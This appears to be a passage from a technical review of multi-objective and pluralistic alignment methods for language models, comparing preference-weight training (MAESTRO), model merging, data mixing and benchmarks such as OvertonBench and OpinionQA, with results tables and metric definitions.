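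A model won't necessarily follow an instruction in its prompt. An earlier method, MO-ODPO, uses a similar instruction but trains with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, treating the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred. In MAESTRO's reimplementation on LLaMA-2-7B, the model gave much the same trade-off whatever the prompt requested. If the starting model's answers don't already differ on both objectives, changing the weights rarely changes which answer is preferred, so the model has little to learn from. The original version, which used a larger model and longer training, did produce a range of trade-offs.

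### Training on the weights a model serves worst

A developer who trains one model for all trade-offs must choose which preference weights to train it on. In one experiment, *Which Preferences to Train On?* compared three fixed ways of sampling them: mostly near an even split, evenly across the range, and mostly near the extremes. Sampling mostly near an even split worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

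MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as training proceeds. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, attach preference weights from the current distribution, and let the model answer.
2. Score each answer on every objective by comparing it with the other answers in the batch, then average those scores using the answer's preference weights.
3. Shift the distribution towards the preference weights whose answers scored low.
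4. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and make a reinforcement-learning update.

This applies the max-min idea to preference weights instead of groups. But a low score doesn't always mean that more training would help. In the earlier example, the three models scored (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). The best available weighted score is 0.9 for someone who cares only about helpfulness and 0.6 for someone who weights both objectives equally, so even a perfectly trained model would seem to serve the second person worse.

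MAESTRO concentrated on intermediate weights, which the team interprets as finding the real conflicts. It may also have concentrated on weights where scores had little room to improve. Comparing each score with the best achievable for those weights would distinguish the two cases, but finding that best score requires the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

### MAESTRO compared with merging

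*Which Preferences to Train On?* compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B with low-rank adapters, using BeaverTails, HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. Reward models scored the answers at 11 settings of the preference weights. Besides hypervolume, the paper measured the average weighted reward at the requested weights, which helps identify a model that covers the Pareto front but does not follow the requested weights. It also measured the lowest weighted reward at any setting and the gap between the highest and lowest.

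The GPU-hours below are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the hypervolumes are averages over five random seeds. The first two hypervolume columns use BeaverTails.

| Method | GPU-hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summaries: preferred and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement-learning run per trade-off | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.923 |
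| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.470 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.321 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.790 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.478 |

The 101.94 GPU-hours cover 11 runs of about 9.3 GPU-hours each, so MAESTRO uses about as much compute as training for a single trade-off. Rewarded Soups uses about twice as much because it needs two runs, one per expert. On the two BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO also had the highest average reward at the requested weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 0.76 at the setting with the worst results, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for Rewarded Soups.

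Bone Soups, which trains its experts on mixed rewards, is level with MAESTRO on summaries. Their hypervolumes differ by 0.008, which is much less than MAESTRO's standard deviation of 0.111 across seeds. Bone Soups had a higher average reward on summaries (0.645 against 0.604) and did better at the worst-served setting. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes the two methods as comparable on humour and helpfulness rather than on summaries, but MAESTRO's hypervolume on humour and helpfulness is 27% larger.

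Bone Soups and Panacea may have been at a disadvantage. The team ran Bone Soups without the step that moves the merged model further from the starting model, because the released code tunes this step on data that overlap the training set. The team also had to write its own version of Panacea. Neither problem affects the comparison with Rewarded Soups.

MAESTRO's plotted fronts matched or exceeded those of models trained separately for each trade-off. This is surprising, since a model trained for one trade-off should do at least as well on it as a model that covers them all. Training of the separate models may have stopped too early, or training on one trade-off may have helped MAESTRO with others.

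The team also rescored the existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, probably because it had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. On HH-RLHF, the check showed that the training reward for harmlessness was wrongly high for refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new reward model penalised these refusals. When harmlessness had much of the weight, every method's results got worse on both objectives. The check is more informative on BeaverTails, where most questions are harmful and refusing is more often appropriate.

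Because the objectives appear only in the prompt, a developer can also name an objective the model was not trained on. A MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a front for humour and helpfulness when the team changed only the instruction. Its range was four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. With merging, a new objective normally requires a new expert.

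### Predicting whether two objectives conflict

A developer doesn't need these methods if one response can satisfy both objectives. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) examined whether two measurements that take little compute can identify such cases before MODPO training. One is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs, excluding ties, in which a different response is better on each objective. If the more correct response is the less helpful one in 27 of 1,000 pairs, the conflict rate is 0.027. For the other, the reference model writes one answer to each prompt, a reward model scores the answers on both objectives, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

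They paired helpfulness with four qualities in HelpSteer, a dataset rated by people, and three in UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. They then trained MODPO models at five or six preference weights and used the reward model ArmoRM to score the answers to 400 prompts.

| Paired with helpfulness | Raters | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
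|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.027 | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | People | 0.067 | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | People | 0.202 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | People | 0.226 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Concision | People | 0.774 | 0.16 | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.85 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.192 | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |

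On the human-rated data, the conflict rate ranked the pairs correctly. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, while concision and helpfulness mostly traded off. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the average answer length from 41 to 217 words and moved helpfulness from below the reference model's level to above it.

The trade-off between helpfulness and concision was mild at some weights. At a weight of 0.4, the average answer shrank from 202 words to 84, and the helpfulness score rose slightly, from 0.621 to 0.628. Tsoi and Dönmez don't count this as a joint improvement, presumably because the rise in helpfulness is too small to distinguish from chance.

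On the GPT-4-rated data, the objectives appeared compatible from the measurements, but no model improved on both. Many answers were extremely long and repetitive. One instruction-following model averaged 972 words per answer, and 97% of its answers repeated a four-word phrase. The researchers then regenerated the answers with settings that discourage repetition. The UltraFeedback models' answers became 59% shorter, and their average scores rose by 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second objective. The HelpSteer models' answers became 49% shorter, but their average scores hardly changed.

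With repetition controlled, the models for honesty and instruction-following beat the reference model on both objectives at every weight. The truthfulness models became more helpful but remained less truthful than the reference model, scoring 0.543 to 0.574 against its 0.595. The measurements therefore seem to have been right about two of the three pairs. However, the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the new answers were better or the reward model just gives repetitive answers lower scores.

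The conflict rate also does not measure how much each pair matters. Two objectives could disagree on only 5% of pairs, but those might be the dangerous requests for which harmlessness matters most. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the rate alone did not determine the outcome. When they trained the second reward model only on pairs where instruction-following and helpfulness conflicted, the MODPO models came close to showing a trade-off but did not.

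A developer could calculate a conflict rate for two groups in the same way, by counting the pairs on which their majorities differ. A low rate would suggest that one model can serve both groups, though the same caution about rare but important disagreements applies.

### How far a merged model lands from a directly trained one

Tsoi and Dönmez also measured how well a few trained models can replace models trained at other preference weights. They trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness data, with weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For a new weight such as 0.3, a developer could use the nearest existing model or average the parameters of the models at 0.2 and 0.4. They compared both options with a model trained at each new weight, using 700 prompts.

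In the scores below, a higher reward means more helpful and a higher cost means more harmful.

| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly: reward | Trained directly: cost | Merged: reward | Merged: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |

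At weights other than 0.5, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. That is about a tenth of the range in reward and slightly less in cost, since reward rises by about 10.7 points and cost by 15.6 from the most harmless model to the most helpful one. The nearest trained model differed by 1.06 in reward and 2.32 in cost. With only three trained models, at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest one differed by 2.01 and 2.79.

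These gaps measure differences in either direction. At 0.3, the merged model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that weight. The models trained at 0.7 and 0.9 were worse on both objectives than those trained at 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. Since the researchers trained each model only once, random variation between runs could explain much of this, in which case some of merging's apparent error comes from the trained models it is compared with.

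The test was also easy for merging because it averaged models trained at neighbouring weights, most of which already balanced both objectives. Rewarded Soups averages experts from the two extremes, which usually lie further apart. Every merged model in this test scored between its two neighbours on both measures, so averaging could not match a directly trained model that scored outside that range.

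### Mixing the data or merging the models

Another alternative to merging is to train one model on all the experts' data together. Two papers compare these approaches and favour merging, but both results depend on the baselines they used.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared merging models with training on mixed data as ways to combine safety with general usefulness in six languages. It started from Cohere's Aya 23 model with 8 billion parameters, and the data mixture contained 15% safety data. The best balance came from spherical interpolation, which moves between two experts' parameters along an arc instead of a straight line. With supervised fine-tuning, this merge cut harmful answers by 58.2% and won 72.6% of general comparisons with the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for the mixture were 56.6% and 67.4%. A plain average of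 the experts' parameters won more general comparisons, at 76.0%, but cut harmful answers by only 49.1%.

With DPO, spherical interpolation again beat the mixture, cutting harmful answers by 57.8% compared with 54.7% and winning 78.0% of comparisons compared with 71.0%. This result is less informative than it looks, because the expert trained only on safety data also beat the mixture on both measures, with 68.2% and 75.0%. Either the objectives conflicted little in this test or 15% was a poor ratio for the mixture. The researchers tried several merging coefficients but only one mixture ratio.

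Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared three ways of mixing data with 12 existing merging methods for combining helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best mixture, which filters out conflicting examples, improved Llama-3-8B by an average of 10.2% across the three objectives and Mistral-7B by 1.5%. Plain averaging improved Llama by 7.4% and Mistral by almost nothing, while Rewarded Soups improved Llama by 9.6% and made Mistral 0.2% worse. The paper's own merging method improved them by 15.0% and 3.4%. It separates each expert's update into its main directions, reduces the overlap between different experts' directions, and adds them together.

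On Llama-3-8B, more than three quarters of that 15.0% improvement comes from harmlessness. The harmlessness gain comes entirely from a test of refusals, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The score on the other harmlessness test fell from 91.2 to 89.9. Helpfulness improved by only 1.4%.

Better data mixing can reverse the result. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, first train an expert for each task and record its loss on every example. They then train one model on all the tasks to minimise

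the largest, over tasks i, of the average of max(L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0)

where L is the DPO loss on example z, θ is the new model and θᵢ is the expert for task i. Training concentrates on whichever task is furthest behind its expert and ignores examples on which the new model has caught up. This is the shortfall comparison that MAESTRO lacks, and it is possible here because the experts already exist. One version changes how much each task counts in the loss, and the other changes how often training draws examples from it.

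The researchers used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and averaged its scores over several benchmarks:

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data pooled | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling from each task | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Plain average of the experts | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| Adaptive weighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
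| Adaptive sampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

The plain average beat both ordinary mixtures in two of the three settings, and equal sampling beat it in the third. In all three, the better adaptive version scored 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than the plain average. The adaptive version takes about twice as much training as ordinary DPO because the developer trains the experts first and then the combined model, while merging only requires training the experts.

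Corrado and colleagues assume that one model can usually match every expert. This is plausible when the experts have different skills, but not when they represent groups who want opposite answers to the same prompt. Their objective also averages the loss within each dataset, so a small group would count as much as a large one.

### Where the results disagree

Results conflict on whether plain averaging beats training on combined preferences. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO gave better trade-offs than merged DPO experts, but in Kim and Lee's comparison, described earlier, the plain average of four experts beat MODPO. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues scored the models with the same rewards that had labelled the training data, whereas Kim and Lee used outside benchmarks, and a method can maximise a reward well without improving on anything else.

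Tuning probably explains some of the other differences. Aakanksha and colleagues tuned their merges but not the mixture, while Corrado and colleagues compared an adaptive mixture with an equally weighted average of experts. In both cases, the method that was adjusted more did better. A fair comparison would give each method the same budget for trying ratios, which would favour merging somewhat because testing a new merging coefficient doesn't require a training run.

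All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may follow instructions about preference weights more reliably, which would help methods like MAESTRO, but their experts might also merge better, so it is unclear which approach would do better at larger sizes. Even at this size, the differences of about one point in Tsoi and Dönmez's merging test are uncertain because they come from single runs. MAESTRO's lead over Rewarded Soups is better supported, since it is many times larger than the variation across five seeds.

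Running more seeds would not correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing. Reward models gave high scores for refusing to discuss yogurt, and they may have made compatible objectives look opposed because the answers were repetitive. Such a fault can change the apparent trade-off as well as the average score, since a model that refuses everything looks like the harmless end of a front. None of these studies had people with different preferences judge whether the model trained or merged for their trade-off gave answers they wanted.

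## How mixing methods are tested on pluralistic alignment benchmarks

Benchmarks for pluralistic alignment use evidence from people to try to measure whether people who disagree would each find their view in a model's answers. Tests with reward models can't show this.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three types of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. A trade-off steerable benchmark steers a model to many trade-offs in turn and adds up its scores, which is close to what hypervolume measures. A jury-pluralistic benchmark uses a stated rule to combine the utilities that a panel of people assign to an answer. If two jurors value an answer at 0.9 and 0.1, their suggested formula gives 0.5 when inequality doesn't matter, 0.3 at a middle setting and 0.1 at the max-min end. Most tests of merging and output mixing belong to the first two types, which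 don't need a panel.

Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed work public by 14 October 2026, say that any claim of pluralism has to state whose judgments define success. Those judgments can come from a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and a model can do well by one group's judgments and badly by another's.

### Covering the views people hold

For Overton pluralism, let H be the set of views that people support on a question and M the set of views in the model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

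coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

If people hold four views and the model lists five, three of which match, coverage is 3/4 (0.75) and validity is 3/5 (0.60). A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, but its validity falls if nobody holds the added ones.

The difficult part of measuring Overton pluralism is finding the viewpoints that an answer should cover. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, which finds them by asking people directly. The study recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. For three of 60 questions, each participant wrote down their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it. Participants also voted on statements that others had written. The researchers then grouped people who voted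 alike and treated each cluster as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the cluster's average rating of it is at least 4, and a model's OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints it covers.

The eight models averaged 0.39. An answer that satisfied exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question. A typical answer therefore satisfied two or three of them. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers satisfies it raises the score to 0.687. This is encouraging for output mixing, because different models satisfied different people. But the higher score assumes that users read all eight answers, and a single summary of them might satisfy fewer people.

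Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weighted viewpoints by the number of people who hold them. The average score was then 0.48, while answers that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question would score 0.524. Only one model, DeepSeek V3, scored higher than that. The team suggests that large clusters are harder to satisfy because their members' ratings vary more. Small clusters may also be easier to satisfy by chance. On a question about gun control, 61% of participants held the most common view and about 5% held a mixed position. With about 60 people per question, those clusters would have about 37 and three members, and three people's ratings can easily average 4 by chance.

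The threshold also differs slightly from the team's definition, under which a view counts as covered if most of its holders feel represented. If 60% of a cluster rated an answer 5 and the rest rated it 2, most would feel represented, but the average would be 3.8, so the view would count as missing.

The ranking of models depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the 15 questions from a study of political slant but, by the weighted measure, lowest on the other 45, which cover subjects such as work, religion and family. DeepSeek V3 did almost the reverse. A good OvertonScore for American views on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on another set.

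*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes H from views that people had already expressed. Its method, PLURALEVAL, breaks free-form crowd responses into small claims that don't overlap, then checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. Methods that tailor answers to a user's preferences could also reduce coverage, so a system could improve at steerable pluralism while getting worse at Overton pluralism.

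### Moving towards a group's measured answers

A model that changes its answers when told to speak for a group has not necessarily moved closer to that group. For steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring

Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

where H is now the distribution of the group's measured answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without any mention of the group, P₁ is its distribution when told to represent the group, and D is a distance between distributions. A positive Δ means that steering helped.

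Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and a model supports it 50% of the time by default. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model supports the policy 95% of the time. The shift is in the right direction but exaggerates the group's support, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and Δ is −0.25.

Most tests of mixing methods take their questions from two survey datasets. OpinionQA, from 2023, uses the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and divides respondents into 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, combines Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with the World Values Survey and divides respondents by country.

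Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) report some of the newest scores on GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the name of a country or American political affiliation, along with example questions and answers, and asked it to predict the group's most common answer to new questions. It was right 71.2% of the time on GlobalOpinionQA and 81.0% on OpinionQA when the examples used the groups' real majority answers. Its accuracy was 71.7% and 81.9% when a language model had labelled the examples without human help, by searching for the set of answers that best predicted one another.

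Consistency among the examples mattered more than expected. When the team made the labels less consistent with each other but kept them just as accurate, prediction accuracy fell by about eight points on both datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, that was no better than prompting without examples. The benefits also varied by group. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. They improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. A method that looks for a coherent set of values probably suits committed partisans better than people with mixed views.

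Predicting a group's most common answer is much easier than representing the group. A 51–49 split counts the same as a 99–1 split, so a model could score 100% by always giving the majority's answer and still leave out 49% of the first group.

### Matching how often people give each answer

For distributional pluralism, the simplest distance between a model's answers P and people's answers Q is total variation:

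TV(P, Q) = ½ · (sum over answers y of |P(y) − Q(y)|)

It is the share of probability that would have to move from some answers to others to make the two distributions equal. Many papers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Either distance can be zero for a whole population and large for every group in it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example of a model that reverses two equal groups' preferences:

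| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The example also shows why scores from different papers may not be comparable. For either group, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.278 with logarithms to base 2 and 0.193 with natural logarithms. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.527 with base 2 and 0.439 with natural logarithms.

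The same numbers limit how closely one model for everybody can match both groups. If the model's input doesn't identify the group, both groups get the same distribution of answers. The groups are 0.6 apart, so the model's distances from them must add up to at least 0.6. A merged model that chose A half the time would match the population perfectly but still be 0.3 away from each group. A system can be closer than 0.3 to both groups only if it is told which group it is answering for, which favours methods that choose the preference weights for each user.

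A model can also have a small total variation distance from a group while never giving an answer that some of its members chose. Suppose 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, the same as for a model that gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. KL(people ‖ model) distinguishes the two models, because it is infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that someone chose.

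The size of a model's errors also doesn't show whether it understates or exaggerates differences between countries, a point Wu and Bodhwani credit to a 2026 workshop paper on "flattening" and "caricature". Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another support a proposal. A model that predicts 50% for both and a model that predicts 70% and 30% are each off by 10 points per country, but the first erases the difference between the countries and the second doubles it. Merging two countries' experts equally would tend towards the first error, and exaggerated steering leads to the second.

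### How alignment training narrows the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training on questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The figures are Jensen-Shannon distances from people's answers, so lower is better:

| Model | United States, before | United States, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
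| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, closer to each other than any of these models' answers were to either country's, even before alignment. The GPT-3 row is less reliable because OpenAI no longer offered the original models, and the two versions tested may not be the same model before and after alignment.

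The aligned models' answers were also less varied. The OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA papers had reported the same kind of change. Aligned models resembled the American public less than their unaligned versions did, and their answers were concentrated on a few options when people's answers were spread out.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that some of the variety lost in alignment reappears within individual answers. They drew five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions from Llama 2 7B before and after alignment. Answers to the same question became more alike after alignment, with the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rising from 0.17 to 0.36. But the aligned model more often presented both sides in a single answer, whereas the unaligned model usually argued for yes or for no.

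Length can't fully explain the greater overlap after alignment. Longer answers can share more words because they contain more common ones, and the average length rose from 37 to 412 words. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and overlapped even more, at 0.45.

Lake and colleagues also report that the aligned model lost little useful content. When an unaligned answer contained something that the aligned answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the unaligned answer as unhelpful. The missing content may have been gibberish or irrelevant text, but it may also have included minority views, which GPT-4 might rate as unhelpful too. Presenting both sides of a yes-or-no question is also a low standard, since OvertonBench found about six viewpoints on a typical question.

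The narrowing matters for merging because experts often start from a model that has already had some alignment training. Jang and colleagues built their experts for *Personalized Soups* on Tulu-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model. Sorensen and colleagues found that a Tulu model's answers were a distance of 0.52 from Americans' answers, compared with 0.38 for the LLaMA model it came from. Merging opposed experts moves a model back towards its starting point, so the merged model could have the same narrow range of answers even if the experts had learned a wider one.

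### Answers from real people and from simulated ones

The main resources differ in whose judgments they contain. The descriptions below follow Wu and Bodhwani's inventory and the benchmarks' own papers:

| Resource | Source of the judgments | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American survey panel, 60 groups | Multiple-choice answers |
| GlobalOpinionQA | International surveys, by country | Multiple-choice answers |
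| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Feedback on live conversations with 21 models |
| Community Alignment | Representative samples in five countries | Nearly 200,000 comparisons of answers |
| OvertonBench | 1,208 Americans | Ratings of how well answers represent the rater |
| PLURALEVAL | Natural crowd discussions | Claims that an answer should cover |
| VITAL | Health situations and questions assembled by researchers | Tests of all three forms of pluralism |
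| PERSONA | Simulated people | Profiles and preferences |

PRISM and Community Alignment are closest to what preference training needs, because people judged written answers instead of choosing from a survey's options. PRISM also links each judgment to a detailed profile of the person judging. But it has little data on any one country or person. Its 1,500 participants average only 20 per country, and no user contributed more than 50 examples, which *Drift* (2025), a paper on adapting a model to a user's unstated preferences, notes is too few to train a reliable reward model for that user. The paper adds that people's descriptions of themselves may not match the preferences they reveal when they compare answers.

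PERSONA avoids the shortage by generating profiles of simulated people, combining demographic details based on US census statistics with invented personal traits. A developer can create as many profiles as a test requires and check whether a model responds to each. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a plausible profile cannot replace a real respondent, and that generating many different profiles does not show how common they are. Tests with simulated people can show that a method is controllable, but testing whether it represents a group requires data from that group's members.

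*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) tests a method that learns how to merge experts for a user from the user's choices between pairs of answers. In one set of tests, a language model plays the user from a written description, makes the choices, and then judges the merged model's answers to new prompts. Success shows that merging can recover the preferences that this language model attributes to the person described. In another set, the researchers give each simulated user hidden weights over a list of criteria. These tests don't show how well the method works for real people, but they cleanly test whether it can follow a known set of preferences. One of the baselines merges the experts equally, in the style of Rewarded Soups.

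### Which mixing methods researchers have tested against people's answers

Parameter-merging methods are still usually tested by having reward models or GPT-4 score the model's text for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), which merges separately trained preferences when the model is in use, is tested this way. The crowdworkers who judged *Personalized Soups* applied preferences assigned to a hypothetical user rather than their own.

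Some papers also apply merging to moral values. *Geometry of Values* combines parameter updates and tests the result on 12,000 dilemmas in which two of honesty, justice and autonomy conflict. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* reports that experts for related values tend to be very similar, so changing one expert's share can shift other values too. According to Wu and Bodhwani, neither paper specifies whose judgments define success.

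Methods that combine rewards have been tested differently. Srewa and colleagues' comparisons, described earlier, used survey answers from real countries and demographic groups, but nobody from those groups read the models' outputs.

Researchers have also tested some forms of output mixing on survey data. *Modular Pluralism* presents a system that consults a separate model for each community. According to Wu and Bodhwani, the paper tested steering towards demographic groups on OpinionQA and compared the system's answer probabilities with those of different countries on GlobalOpinionQA. A 2026 method called Demographic Pluralism asks one model to answer from the perspective of many demographic types and combines the predictions to match a country's opinions.

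*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) tests whether a mixture of existing language models can reproduce one person's opinions. It combines the answer distributions of nine models on OpinionQA, using the weights that best match a respondent's choices on some of the questions, and compares the mixture with the best single model and a simple average. However, the method needs that person's own survey answers to set the weights, and it combines multiple-choice probabilities rather than written text.

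For Overton pluralism, the evidence for *Modular Pluralism* is weaker. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, its developers used a program to check whether answers implied values from an existing list, and had people or GPT-4 pick the more pluralistic of two answers. Such comparisons can show that one system improves on another, but not how many views are still missing. VITAL uses the same two tests. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues described earlier, *Modular Pluralism* only equalled GPT-5.4 with instructions to give several views, so the extra community models gave no advantage over prompting a strong model on that dataset of everyday moral situations.

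The published comparisons described here test most merging methods, and multi-objective decoding, with reward models rather than groups of people. Tests of group-reward rules and of systems that mix community or demographic perspectives do draw on groups of people, but most of them compare multiple-choice answers. OvertonBench comes closest to measuring whether people feel represented by a written answer, but all eight models in its human study were general-purpose. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that MaxMin-RLHF also had no direct test of how well it represents different views.

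Wu and Bodhwani's counts show where evidence is thin. They collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related subjects. Only 29 both pursued one of the three forms of pluralism and named a population, country or subgroup as the standard. Some of these count more than once, which gives 38 entries:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
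| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No eligible work tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or subgroup. Such a test would show whether a model treats a group as having one opinion. The survey's notes on the 29 works also don't describe any test of merging experts' parameters.

These counts may not cover the whole field. One coder classified the works, and a zero means only that the search found nothing eligible. Inclusion also doesn't guarantee strong evidence. For example, the survey counts Ali and colleagues' work as subgroup steering, although no member of any subgroup judged the trained models. Only 18 of the 29 works had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

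### Small groups and answer formats

Survey percentages can be poor estimates of a small group's opinions. Suppose a question has five equally popular answers and a model knows a group's true opinions exactly. Because of random sampling alone, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the survey result would average about 0.11 if the survey reached 50 members of the group, and about 0.04 if it reached 500. The smaller group would appear worse served even though the model represents both perfectly. A developer who applied the max-min rule to such scores could train the model to fit noise in the smallest sample.

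Dividing people into smaller groups makes this worse. A model that does well for women and for people over 65 may still do poorly for women over 65, and the survey may have reached only a few of them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of respondents in each group and the uncertainty of each estimate. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, because a model that invents differences on those questions is relying on stereotypes.

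Results also depend on how researchers get answers from the model. They can read the probabilities of the answer letters, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to state percentages, and these methods can give different results. For example, a model might correctly state that residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over car-free streets, yet recommend the same option every time someone asks for its view. The percentages show that the model knows public opinion, but users who ask for its view would see only the one recommendation.

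Multiple-choice questions also leave out the reasons behind an answer. Two residents may both oppose car-free streets, one because of a disability and the other because of a shop that depends on deliveries. A model may match the percentage of opponents without being able to produce either reason. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* argues that multiple-choice tests miss the variety of perspectives in opinionated writing, so it extracts perspectives from text written by people and by models and compares them.

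### Automated judges

Asking people to rate every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their participants' ratings. They gave it what each participant had written and the participant's ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

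The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human ratings and from the judge. However, each calculation used the judge's predictions for only one model and kept the human ratings for the other seven. The rank correlation between the judge's eight published scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. For example, the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh.

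Mahbub and colleagues used this automated benchmark to test steering towards political groups in open-ended answers. Answers written with the model-labelled examples scored 4.29, compared with 4.44 for examples based on human labels. These scores are the judge's estimates of how well an answer represents a group, so they can't be compared with OvertonScores, which measure the share of viewpoints covered. The 0.15 difference is also hard to interpret because the judge's typical error for one person is several times as large, although averaging over many people removes some of that error.

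Automated judges can also fail at more basic steps. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines structured online debates with Reddit discussions, found that language models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point before arguing against it. A judge with these faults could give a model credit for a view that its answer mentions only to dismiss. In the comparison by Jang and colleagues described earlier, switching from GPT-4 to human judges reversed the ranking of parameter merging and multi-objective training.

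### Candidate answers that are too alike

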